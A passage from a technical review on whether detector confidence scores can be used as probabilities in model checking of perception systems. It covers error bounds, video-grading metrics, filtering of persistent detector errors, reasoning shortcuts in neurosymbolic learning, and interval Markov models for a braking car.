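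Watson and colleagues avoid this problem by building a separate Markov chain for each condition, provided the conditions that matter are known. *Target Tracking* (2024) uses a similar approach for car radars. It first calculates the chance of successive detections for a fixed spatial layout, then averages over layouts.

### How errors grow with the number of steps

A general bound shows how accurate the transition probabilities have to be. It compares two Markov chains with the same states, one with the true probabilities and one with the modeller's. It assumes that in every state, their distributions over the next state differ by at most e in total variation, which means that the two chains' probabilities of moving to any given set of states differ by at most e.

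Now start both chains in the same state and draw their moves jointly. As long as they are in the same state, it is possible to draw the moves so that they agree with probability at least 1 − e. The two runs are therefore still identical after n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. Identical runs satisfy the same formulas, so for any formula φ about the first n steps

$$\bigl|P_{\text{true}}(\varphi) - P_{\text{model}}(\varphi)\bigr| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^n \;\le\; n\,e$$

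The tighter of these limits cannot be improved in general. If the true probability of "clear" is 0.99 in each frame, independently, and the automaton rounds it to 1, the computed probability of "clear" in all 30 frames is 1 instead of 0.74. The difference is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 0.26, which equals the limit.

An error of 0.01 per step therefore allows an error of 0.26 over 30 steps and 0.95 over 300. Guaranteeing a satisfaction probability to within 0.001 over 300 steps requires e to be about three in a million. Having several propositions makes this harder, because five scores that are each off by 0.01 can shift the probabilities of a frame's states by nearly 0.05, even if the propositions are independent.

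A detector's published calibration error cannot be used as e in this formula, because calibration error is an average and e must hold in every state. The calibrated score of 0.50 that should be 0.90 after a frame with a pedestrian and 0.10 after a frame without one has a calibration error of zero, but its e is 0.40. If ten frames in a row get this score, the automaton gives a probability of 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001 that a pedestrian is present throughout. The correct transition probabilities give 0.5 × 0.9⁹ = 0.19, almost 200 times as high.

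### Comparisons with human ratings

The most direct evidence on multiplied scores comes from video grading, where the scores can be compared with people's judgements. To test NeuS-V, Sharan and colleagues made 640 videos by giving 160 prompts to four generators. Twenty people rated how well each video matched its prompt and were told to ignore visual quality. The Pearson correlation between NeuS-V's scores and these ratings (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none) was 0.48 for Gen-3, 0.54 for CogVideoX-5B, 0.55 for T2V-Turbo-v2 and 0.62 for Pika.

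These correlations are moderate, and they were less consistent for more complex prompts. They ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 with one temporal operator in the formula and from 0.27 to 0.44 with two. With three they ranged from −0.01 to 0.78, but only 20 prompts were this complex, so chance could explain much of the spread. The correlations also depended heavily on the vision-language model. When each model judged single frames and the same logic was applied to both, InternVL2-8B gave correlations of 0.29 to 0.51 and LLaMA-3.2 gave −0.02 to 0.16.

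In November 2026, Do, Le and colleagues (2026), in *FVScore*, tested NeuS-V again on four other collections of rated videos. One was their own FVBench, with 400 videos from the recent generators Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0. They compared it with a vision-language model that simply grades the whole video, and with their own method, FVScore:

| Rated videos | NeuS-V | NeuS-V, rank correlation | Model grading the whole video | FVScore |
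|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVBench | 0.263 | 0.375 | 0.360 | 0.579 |
| EvalCrafter | 0.217 | 0.210 | 0.691 | 0.734 |
| VideoFeedback | 0.151 | 0.123 | 0.428 | 0.564 |
| VideoFeedback2 | 0.164 | 0.157 | 0.615 | 0.705 |

NeuS-V still did better on all four than VBench, the older metric Sharan and colleagues compared it with. But it did worse than prompting a model for a grade without using any logic.

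On FVBench, NeuS-V's scores bunched between 0 and 0.2. Do and colleagues attribute this to multiplying confidences across frames to evaluate "always", which lets a single error collapse the whole score. When they doubled the number of frames, the correlation fell to about 0.1 on both FVBench and EvalCrafter.

The scores must also have put the videos in the wrong order, because bunching alone cannot explain the poor results. Squeezing all scores towards zero without changing their order would leave the rank correlation intact, but on three of the four collections it is as low as the ordinary correlation. Multiplication can also cause misranking, because a single misjudged frame can push a good video below a mediocre one.

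In another experiment that better isolates the operators, Do and colleagues kept FVScore's propositions and vision models, switched off its final adjustment to human judgement, and replaced only its temporal operators with the strict originals. The correlation for how well videos match their prompts fell from 0.550 to 0.091 on FVBench and from 0.558 to 0.368 on VideoFeedback.

The gap between the two sets of NeuS-V results could also have other causes. The videos, prompts and raters all differ, and each team tested its own method on a benchmark it had built. FVBench's prompts are particularly demanding, with deadlines, exceptions and up to ten interacting clauses, but that cannot explain the 0.217 on EvalCrafter, whose prompts describe single events.

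Do and colleagues found that dense sampling also picks up blurred images in which detectors briefly lose an object. This affected FVScore on FVBench, even though FVScore averages over frames instead of multiplying. Its correlation fell from 0.550 to 0.520 with twice the frames and to 0.277 with four times as many. Blur could therefore account for part of NeuS-V's fall. But doubling the frames lowered FVScore's correlation by only 0.03, so multiplication seems the more likely cause of most of NeuS-V's fall.

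Agreement with human ratings does not measure calibration, however. A method that always returned half the correct probability would still correlate perfectly with it. The raters on FVBench also graded by degree, giving 0.6 to 0.8 to a video that met the main requirements with minor errors, whereas a temporal formula is either true or false of a video. A correlation of 0.2 therefore does not prove that the satisfaction probabilities are wrong, just as a correlation of 0.9 would not prove that videos given a probability of 0.55 satisfy the formula 55 per cent of the time. The way the product changes with the frame rate is stronger evidence against reading it as a probability.

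### Operators that do not multiply

FVScore evaluates each proposition separately, using what Do and colleagues call soft operators. "Always" is the average score over the frames, and "eventually" is the highest score. "A until B" uses the lowest score of A before B occurs. An average of 0.99 stays 0.99 whether there are 30 frames or 300, and one bad frame in 30 can lower it by at most 0.033.

The results are then no longer probabilities of the formulas. The average of calibrated scores is the expected share of frames in which the proposition is true. The probability that it is true in every frame is at most the lowest score, so the average can only match or overestimate that probability. If a crossing is certainly clear in 29 frames and certainly blocked in one, "always clear" is false, but the average is 0.97. The highest score can only match or underestimate the probability that something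 eventually happens, because that probability is at least as high as the probability that it happens in any single frame.

This trade-off may work well for grading videos, but it is a poor one for safety. Do and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can give too little weight to a brief but catastrophic violation. Their final adjustment ignores violations that viewers would consider negligible, which further raised the correlation with human judgments on FVBench, from 0.550 to 0.579. However, even a negligible violation makes the formula false.

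### Filtering and tracking

A hidden Markov model keeps the probability reading and drops the independence between frames. It treats the true state as a Markov chain that nobody observes directly, with transition probabilities A(s′, s), and each report r as evidence about the state at that moment. Each frame updates the belief b about the current state:

$$b_t(s) \;\propto\; P(r_t \mid s) \sum_{s'} A(s',s)\, b_{t-1}(s')$$

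The sum predicts the new state from the old belief, and multiplying by the factor in front corrects that prediction using the new report. This is called filtering. In a recorded video, later frames can also be used to correct the estimates for earlier ones.

Suppose "pedestrian" scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 in three frames, the base rate is one half, and presence or absence carries over to the next frame with probability 0.9. A video automaton multiplies the scores, so the probability that the pedestrian is there throughout is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.41. The hidden Markov model also multiplies by the base rate and the two carry-over probabilities, which gives the sequence "present in all three frames" a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.164. The weights of all eight possible sequences add up to 0.176, so the probability is 0.164 / 0.176 = 0.93. This is higher than 0.41 because someone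 who is visible before and after a blurred frame was very probably there during it.

A model checker can use such results directly. Given all the images, the sequence of true states is still a Markov chain, so the automaton can keep its one layer per frame. The only change is that each state needs its own probabilities for the next layer. The carry-over probabilities must come from labelled video and match the frame rate.

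Ordinary filtering still assumes that the detector's errors are independent given the true state. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that this is unrealistic, because "detections at nearby timesteps are highly correlated". They give two examples from the KITTI driving scenes:

- A car has been tracked for some time, so the tracker gives it a probability of 0.999 of existing. The detector then misses it for three steps. If each miss has an independent probability of 0.05, the probability falls to 0.11, even though the car is still there. If misses tend to persist, it falls only to 0.875.
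- A bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together look like a car to the detector, with a score of about 0.15. If the tracker treats four such detections as independent evidence, they can raise the probability that a car exists to 0.998.

Motro and Ghosh's solution is to add the missing causes to the hidden state. Each object is either detectable or not at any moment, and this changes by a small Markov chain of its own. Each tracked object is also either genuine or false, and a false one can persist. They tested the tracker on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles, using a standard score that falls with misses, false alarms and confusions between objects:

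| Detector | Full tracker | Without persistent misses | Without persistent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, a strong laser-based network | 86.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 |
| VoxelJones, a simple laser-based detector | 74.7 | 73.4 | 60.6 |
| Camera network with sparse laser data | 46.5 | 45.7 | 33.4 |

Allowing for persistent false alarms helped far more than allowing for persistent misses. These figures measure tracking accuracy, so they support the idea that errors persist, but they don't show that the tracker's probabilities are calibrated.

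### Error models with memory

In a closed-loop model, the same idea requires only a small change. A confusion matrix gives the probability of a miss in each state but treats every frame as a fresh draw. A two-state Markov chain for "detected" and "missed" has two parameters instead, the overall miss rate m and the average length L of a gap in frames:

$$P(\text{missed} \to \text{missed}) = 1 - \frac{1}{L}, \qquad P(\text{detected} \to \text{missed}) = \frac{m}{(1-m)\,L}$$

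With a miss rate of 10 per cent and an average gap of five frames, the probability of a miss is 0.8 after a miss and 0.022 after a detection. The probability that a given frame and the next eight are all misses is then 0.1 × 0.8⁸ = 0.017. For a detector with the same confusion matrix but independent misses, it is one in a billion. A modeller can represent the difference in PRISM by adding one variable that records whether the detector found the object in the previous frame, which at most doubles the number of states.

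Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used such a chain to test the driving software Apollo in a simulator. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light while the chain hid that vehicle for periods of varying length. Detecting the vehicle in more frames reduced collisions until the share of frames with a detection reached about 75 per cent, and further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

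They chose those parameters by hand. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated them from data by running Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings and comparing its output with the labels. They divided the surroundings into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility in each, and fitted a separate chain for each combination of zone and visibility. Because many combinations have few examples, they also used data from neighbouring zones to fit each chain.

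Memory is only part of a realistic error model. In a simulation with a jaywalking pedestrian, the camera-only version came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 per cent of runs and the laser version in none. Both detected the pedestrian at similar rates, and the difference came from the camera's position errors. The fitted chains also have half-second steps, the interval between nuScenes labels, so a modeller cannot use them unchanged for a detector that runs ten times a second.

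Another approach does not assume a particular form of dependence. In *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors*, Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues (2020) calculate how often an alarm based on a temporal formula will be wrong, using labelled output from the detectors behind it. The engineer lists which readings are independent, and the method breaks the error rate down into simpler probabilities that can be estimated from the data. They tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to find a pipeline again within a set time of losing it. The estimates were about as accurate as those from testing the alarm directly, and more accurate when data were scarce, but they depended on the list of independent readings being right.

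All these methods require measurements of how long errors last, which seem to be much scarcer than error rates. Motro and Ghosh show individual episodes of a few time steps, not a distribution. *Following the Flow* (2026), which detects small moving objects with event cameras, comes closer. It records a hit or a miss for each object in every frame, then compares detectors by the average length of runs of consecutive hits and by the longest run of misses. Anyone with labelled video can make the same count, and counting how often a miss follows a miss gives the transition probabilities of the two-state chain. Separate photographs, such as those in ImageNet and COCO, cannot provide this information, however many there are, so a recalibration map fitted on them cannot show whether its scores can be multiplied over time.

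## Does training a detector through logical rules make its scores better probabilities?

All the frameworks described so far put scores from an already trained detector into a formula. Neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules, trains the network through the formula instead. Training compares each final answer with its label in the training data and adjusts the scores that led to wrong answers. The answers can become accurate and well calibrated while the scores for the facts behind them, which a model checker needs, stay badly wrong.

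### From digit scores to a sum

The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). It extends ProbLog, a programming language in which basic facts have probabilities and rules derive further facts from them. DeepProbLog adds neural predicates, which are facts whose probabilities come from a network's softmax output. Manhaeve and colleagues write that this works as long as the output "can be interpreted as a probability". A video automaton makes the same assumption.

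The program computes the probability of an answer y for an image x by adding up all the combinations of facts that lead to it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\ \text{that gives}\ y}\ \prod_i P(c_i \mid x)$$

A satisfaction probability in a video automaton is the same kind of sum of products.

In their main example, the network never receives a label for a single digit. It gets pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, labelled only with their sum. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, the label is 8, and the network currently gives these probabilities:

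| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 |

Three combinations add up to 8. They are 3 + 5 with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, 5 + 3 with 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and 2 + 6 with 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The program therefore gives the correct sum a probability of 0.49, and the loss is −ln 0.49 = 0.71.

The training step then changes the network as if someone had labelled the first image as a 3 with probability 0.42/0.49 = 0.86, a 5 with 0.12 and a 2 with 0.02. These targets are the network's own scores, reweighted by the rule. If the network had initially favoured 5 for the first image and 3 for the second, the same label would have strengthened that mistake. Other pairs can correct it, because a network that reads every 3 as a 5 gets the sum of two 3s wrong.

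The loss is a proper scoring rule for the sum, so it rewards a calibrated probability for the sum. It constrains the digit probabilities only through the probabilities they give to the sums.

### When the right answer leaves the facts open

Suppose the training data say only whether exactly one of two facts A and B is true. With scores a and b, the program computes

$$P(\text{exactly one}) = a(1-b) + (1-a)b$$

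Replacing a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b gives the same result. A network that swaps true and false for both facts therefore has the same loss on every image as one that gets both right, and more data of this kind cannot help detect the swap. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network this way 20 times on images of 0s and 1s. All 20 runs learned to give the right answer, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

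Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut. They define it as a distribution over the facts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true one. If each image determines the facts and the facts determine the answer, the basic shortcuts can be counted. Let β(g) be the answer that the rules give for the true facts g, and let α be a fixed way of misreading those facts. Then α is a shortcut if

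$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every combination } g \text{ in the training data}$$

In their driving example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light is still always right about whether to stop. But an ambulance that uses the same network, and is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, may drive into the pedestrian. A model checker also reuses the network's outputs in this way, since it puts the pedestrian score into a requirement that wasn't used in training.

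According to Marconato and colleagues, four things determine which shortcuts exist: the rules, the combinations of facts in the training data, the loss, and the structure of the network. The count for two small rules shows how much the first and last matter. It assumes that all four combinations of A and B occur in training:

| Rule | Misreadings if the network can mix the facts up | Misreadings if each score depends only on its own fact |
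|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of A and B | 15 | 1 |
| At least one of A and B | 26 | 0 |

Shortcuts also depend on the training data. If every training image with a pedestrian also shows a red light, the second rule has a shortcut even in the last column, because a network that never reports pedestrians still always stops correctly.

Keeping the facts apart worked very well in a test on digit addition with all pairs of digits. Of the DeepProbLog models that had learned the sums almost perfectly, 97 per cent had a shortcut when the network could mix the two digits up, and none did when it could not. The facts are easy to separate when each digit has its own image, but a pedestrian and a traffic light usually appear in the same picture.

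Some shortcuts can be found before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) searches exhaustively for alternative readings that satisfy the rules and adds constraints to exclude them. But *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that ordinary gradient training has no mechanism for escaping a shortcut once it has settled on one.

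### How overconfident the facts are

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) found in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* that the facts affected by a shortcut had high scores, which makes the shortcut more harmful than if the scores were low. Their MNIST-Half test uses sums of the digits 0 to 4, chosen so that only the 0 can be identified from the sums. DeepProbLog got over 90 per cent of the sums right but fewer than half of the digits. The calibration error was 2 percentage points for the sums and 69 for the digits, so checking calibration on the sums alone would not have revealed the problem.

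BEARS, their remedy, is an ensemble. It trains several networks one after another on the same answers, and rewards each new network for reading the facts differently from the earlier ones. The final score is the average. Where the rules determine a fact, the networks have to agree and the score stays high, while for other facts they disagree and the average is less extreme. The calibration errors below are in percentage points:

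| Test | DeepProbLog | With BEARS |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, digits | 69 | 37 |
| MNIST-Half, digits in sums not seen in training | 87 | 38 |
| BDD-OIA, all facts together | 84 | 58 |
| BDD-OIA, facts for driving on or stopping | 75 | 14 |
| BDD-OIA, facts for turning right | 79 | 10 |
| BDD-OIA, facts for turning left | 59 | 2 |

BDD-OIA consists of real dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no facts, and rules use these facts to derive whether the car may drive on, stop or turn. An ordinary ensemble also encourages its members to differ but ignores the rules, and it reduced the error on MNIST-Half only from 69 to 64 points. BEARS is clearly better, but an error of 37 or 58 points is still far too large for a transition probability.

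### The dispute over independence

DeepProbLog normally multiplies the probabilities of the facts, which treats them as independent given the image. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) argues that this causes the overconfidence, which has been disputed since.

They use the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. If a model gives the lamps scores r and g and treats them as independent, it satisfies this rule with probability 1 − rg, which equals 1 only if r or g is 0. Suppose the image shows that one lamp is on but not which. The correct probabilities are then 0.5 for "only red" and 0.5 for "only green". An independent model with r = g = 0.5 instead gives a probability of 0.25 to both lamps being on together, so training it on the rule pushes it to rule out one colour without evidence.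 They prove that, in general, an independent model can satisfy a rule with certainty only if it sets the probabilities of some facts to exactly 0 or 1 and those facts alone guarantee that the rule holds.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blamed the training data instead. The earlier analysis had used only examples that obey the rule. When they added examples that break it, with both lamps on (shown as two images of a 1), DeepProbLog learned to recognise each lamp almost perfectly. A network with one softmax over all four combinations, which does not assume independence, did worse. For images that obeyed the rule, it gave the highest probability to the same one of the three permitted combinations, whichever lamp was on. They also argued that independence does not limit what DeepProbLog can express, since a programmer can always add auxiliary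 random facts that link the others.

In their reply, van Krieken and colleagues (the 2025 paper with the 20 runs) accept that result but say the task contains no shortcut. The network can learn what a 1 looks like from the examples with both lamps on, and then identify the 0s from the other examples. "Exactly one of A and B" provides no such information. To represent uncertainty about the swap, a model should give each fact a probability of 0.5, but if it treats the facts as independent, each of the four combinations gets 0.25 and the probability of "exactly one" drops to 0.5. They prove that an independent model can represent uncertainty between shortcuts only in very limited cases, essentially where training settles some facts completely and leaves the others completely open. They add that auxiliary facts solve the problem, but a program that uses them no longer assumes independence.

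Their own experiment shows that dropping the assumption is not enough. They compared an independent model with one that predicts the second fact after taking the first into account. For the second model they also tried a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over all the combinations that fit the answer. All three gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but their calibration errors for the facts, in percentage points, were very different:

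| Model | Traffic light (no shortcut) | Exactly one (shortcut) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual loss | 0.2 | 55 |
| Dependent, usual loss | 0.1 | 55 |
| Dependent, even-spread loss | 15 | 10 |

The even-spread loss removes most of the overconfidence where a shortcut exists, but it needlessly lowers the model's confidence where none does. A modeller would have to know in advance whether a shortcut exists.

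The disagreement is now narrower than the titles suggest. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls independence "a modelling choice" and notes that the results about overconfidence apply only to neurosymbolic models that assume it. Video automata assume independence, so training a detector through one would be subject to these limits. For instance, if the labels recorded only whether a pedestrian and a cyclist ever appear together, the network could swap the two without penalty.

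### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, drop independence while keeping most of its computational advantages. Their network starts with all facts hidden and reveals them gradually, taking into account those already revealed. With "exactly one of A and B", it can choose A at random and then set B to the opposite, so each valid combination comes up half the time and the invalid ones never do. The program derives an answer from each of many such samples, and the most frequent answer wins.

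On MNIST-Half, the calibration error for the digits was 4.6 points, against 36.8 for BEARS and 69.4 for DeepProbLog. The share of digits read correctly rose to 71 per cent, whereas BEARS had left it at 43. But this was the better of two versions, which needs the rules in a form that allows efficient exact calculation. The other version had an error of 37.9. Even the better version got only 28 per cent of the unfamiliar sums right. On the driving images, where only the simpler version was practical, the error was 18.9 points, compared with 16.0 for BEARS and 38.9 for DeepProbLog. (These figures are much lower than those in the BEARS paper, so the two papers probably average over the facts differently.)

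A model that represents uncertainty correctly still creates two problems for model checking. The first is that the uncertainty is about combinations, so an automaton that receives separate scores for A and B and multiplies them loses any dependence between the two, such as that between a bicycle and its rider.

The other problem is that an even spread reflects ignorance about which alternative is true, rather than how often each one is true. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the uniform distribution as the desired one when the data cannot separate the alternatives. Suppose a red light is the reason in nine out of ten cases where a car has to stop for just one of the two reasons. A pedestrian score of 0.5 is then five times too high. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026)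 adds background knowledge about the hidden facts to the training loss. This could favour the more likely alternative, but somebody has to supply that knowledge.

### What fixes the facts

The most direct remedy is to label some of the facts themselves, but a few labels are not always enough. On MNIST-EvenOdd, where training includes only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, Marconato and colleagues found that labelling some digits did not help DeepProbLog until they added a penalty that encourages the network to use all digits equally often. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses only one labelled example per fact and classifies each image by its similarity to these examples. This requires images of the same fact to lie close together in the network's internal representation.

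Training on a second task can also rule out a shortcut. If the training data include labels for both whether exactly one of A and B is true and whether both are true, the swap no longer works, because it turns "neither" into "both". This requires that the two tasks depend on the same facts and that the shortcuts allowed by the first task give wrong answers on the second.

| Remedy | What it needs | F1 score for the facts, DeepProbLog |
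|---|---|---|
| Labels on some digits, MNIST-EvenOdd | Annotators | 0.1 before and after |
| The same labels with the penalty | Annotators, and digits that occur about equally often | from 0.1 to 88 |
| One labelled example per digit, MNIST-EvenOdd | Images that cluster by digit | from 4 to 96 |
| Learning sums and products together | Answers for both tasks | 99.8, against 0 for sums alone and 38 for products alone |
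| Labels on the facts, BDD-OIA | Annotators | from 39 to 61 |

Ensembles such as BEARS need no labels on facts, but they need five to ten networks, and they mainly reduce confidence in wrong facts without correcting them. They can also help choose which facts to label. On a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels where the BEARS ensemble's uncertainty was highest, and accuracy on the facts passed 90 per cent after 50 requests. When they used DeepProbLog's own scores instead, accuracy levelled off at about 75 per cent, no better than when labels were chosen at random.

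The rules themselves also contributed little on the driving data. Marconato and colleagues trained one network on the fact labels alone, and its F1 score for the facts was 60.3. Training with both the labels and the rules gave 60.5. F1 does not measure calibration, but the comparison suggests that the improvement came from the labels. Anyone with such labels can also use them to fit a recalibration map or compute a confusion matrix for an ordinary detector.

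## Can intervals or error counts replace the scores?

An engineer with labelled data can replace the scores in a closed-loop model with measured frequencies of how often the detector reports an obstacle in each situation. Păsăreanu, Badithela and their colleagues did this with confusion matrices, but they mostly treated each frequency as exact. An interval also shows how uncertain the frequency is. Models built from intervals can give a guarantee for the whole system, but they need a lot of data, and the guarantee doesn't cover changed conditions or errors that persist from one frame to the next.

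### Probabilities known only within limits

For an interval Markov decision process, the model checker computes the lowest and highest satisfaction probabilities across all policies and all sets of transition probabilities within the intervals.

Suppose a car passes through three distance ranges on its way to an obstacle, takes one image in each, and stops in time if it detects the obstacle at least once. The detection probability is between 0.2 and 0.4 in the farthest range, between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle one, and between 0.8 and 0.9 in the nearest. The lowest probability of stopping is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.92 and the highest is 1 − 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.982, so a careful modeller would claim only 0.92. The worst case here is at the lower limits, but for a requirement that false alarms can violate, it may be at an upper limit.

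PRISM can check such models directly. The calculation stays manageable because PRISM can choose the worst values separately for each state and step. FACT, which was so slow for the taxiing plane, searches for one set of values that is worst for the whole run. PRISM's results can be more pessimistic because the same unknown probability may take different values on different visits to a state.

### From counts to intervals

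Cleaveland and colleagues build an interval model of a car that has to brake for an obstacle. Their data are pairs consisting of the car's true state, such as its distance from the obstacle, and a 1 or 0 for whether the detector reported the obstacle. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the range of states into bins, for instance one for every 5 metres of distance.
2. Count the frames and the detections in each bin.
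3. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability in each bin.
4. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection probability within the bin.
5. Combine the intervals with a model of the controller and the car's motion, and run the model checker.

For the third step they use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true probability at least as often as its confidence level states, however small the sample. With k detections in n frames and an allowed error of α, the interval is

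$$\left[\,B^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\right),\;\; B^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\right)\right]$$

where B⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters a and b. At the lower limit, k or more detections would have a probability of only α/2. At the upper limit, the same is true of k or fewer detections.

The more bins a model has, the more likely it is that at least one interval is wrong. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore divide the allowed error equally among the bins. With 20 bins and an overall error of 5 per cent, each bin gets 0.25 per cent, and the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most 20 × 0.25 = 5 per cent. For 90 detections in 100 frames, the smaller allowed error widens the interval from 0.82–0.95 to about 0.78–0.97.

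Peper and colleagues use the same formula in their interval model, but they divide the error only among the possible estimates within each state, not across states. At 95 per cent confidence per state, a 576-state model like one of theirs could have, on average, up to 29 states where a true probability lies outside its interval.

### Variation inside a bin

A confidence interval for a bin describes the average detection probability over the bin, but the car is always at one particular distance. In one of their tests, Cleaveland and colleagues use an artificial detector whose detection probability at distance x metres is

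$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1\,(x-35)}}$$

This gives a detection probability of 0.50 at 35 metres and 0.62 at 30 metres. If an engineer tests 1,000 frames spread evenly across the bin between these distances, they should find about 562 detections, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 0.59. That interval contains the average probability for the bin but excludes the true probability at both ends.

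To allow for this, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression to all the data to estimate the detection probability for every state. They take the difference δ between the highest and lowest estimates within the bin and widen the interval by δ at each end. In the example δ is 0.12, so the interval becomes 0.41 to 0.72. The widening is enough if δ is at least as large as the true variation in detection probability within the bin, because the average lies within the range of the true probabilities.

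Larger bins contain more frames, which narrows the confidence intervals, but the detection probability varies more within each bin and δ grows. Smaller bins have the opposite effects and also make the model larger.

The fitted curve could supply the probabilities on its own, with a confidence interval. Cleaveland and colleagues tried this and found that the interval did not contain the true probabilities often enough. The interval measures uncertainty about the curve's parameters, assuming that the true probabilities follow a logistic curve.

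### The theorem and its assumptions

With ψ for a safety requirement, the main theorem states that the real system's probability of meeting it lies within the model checker's range:

$$P_{\text{system}}(\psi) \in \bigl[\,P^{\min}_{\text{model}}(\psi),\; P^{\max}_{\text{model}}(\psi)\,\bigr]$$

The proof shows that this holds with confidence 1 − α, where α is the error shared among the bins. The result therefore involves two probabilities. The range is for a probability over runs of the car. The confidence is over datasets, which means that if many teams each collected a dataset and built a model, at least a fraction 1 − α of them would get a correct range.

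The theorem has two stated conditions. First, the model of the controller and the motion must include every move that the real car could make, which engineers know how to ensure. Second, δ must be at least as large as the true variation in the detection probability in every bin. The data do not guarantee this. If a reflection makes the detector fail between 22 and 23 metres, the logistic curve will smooth over the failure and δ will be too small. Cleaveland and colleagues report that the condition was "largely upheld" in their experiments and leave its theoretical study to future work.

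The proof also assumes that the detector has a fixed probability of firing in each state, regardless of what happened earlier in the run. The interval model allows some dependence between frames, because the checker may choose a different value at every step, but only if the detection probability given the whole history of the run always stays within the interval. The detector described earlier, whose gaps average five frames, has a miss probability of 0.8 after a miss and 0.022 after a detection. An interval around its average miss probability of 0.10, such as 0.05 to 0.15, contains neither value.

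### Two braking experiments

In both experiments, the car approaches a stationary obstacle and must never come within 5 metres of it. When the detector fires, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking, depending on the distance and speed. Otherwise, the car does not brake. The runs used for comparison start 50 metres away at 20 metres per second.

The artificial detector let Cleaveland and colleagues compare the results with known detection probabilities. The other experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a version of the YOLO11 network as the detector. They built the models from 181,000 frames collected during 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then simulated 500 braking runs, of which 330 ended in a crash. The 95 per cent interval for the crash probability is 0.62 to 0.70, so the interval for the probability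 of meeting the requirement is 0.30 to 0.38.

The table shows when the range from the model checker contained the safety probability observed in the runs:

| Model of the detector | Artificial detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals (full method) | For all bin widths | For all bin widths |
| Intervals without widening | Only for very small bins | Only for small bins |
| Point estimates | Much like the row above, with narrower ranges | Never |
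| Intervals from the logistic regression alone | Almost the same result as with the true probabilities | Not for small bins |

The regression worked well on the artificial detector because the true curve was logistic, and less well on YOLO11, whose true curve may not be. The point estimates also produced a range instead of a single number, because the model divides the distance into cells and does not determine which cell the car enters next.

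The most useful result for a modeller is that the point estimates failed in CARLA, even though they came from the same 181,000 frames as the intervals. The full method's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because a range from 0 to 1 would contain every true value, and Cleaveland and colleagues describe their bounds as quite conservative for larger bins. In the artificial experiment, widening by 0.7 × δ was still enough. The car in CARLA also crashed in two thirds of its runs, so that experiment doesn't establish whether the method could show that a much safer car is safe.

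### What happens to the score

The method uses only whether the detector fired, so the score affects the model only through the reporting threshold. If an engineer recalibrated the scores with an increasing function and moved the threshold to match, the counts and the model checker's result would stay the same. The method can therefore be used with a badly calibrated detector.

Ignoring the score also discards information that a controller could use, for example to brake gently after a weak detection and hard after a strong one. Cleaveland and colleagues note that the detector's output may come from any fixed finite set, so an engineer could use three outcomes, such as "confident report", "weak report" and "no report", and count each, much as Calinescu and colleagues did.

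The only detector errors in the braking model are misses, because an obstacle is always present. Checking that a car also avoids braking for nothing requires a second set of counts from empty roads.

### The cost in data

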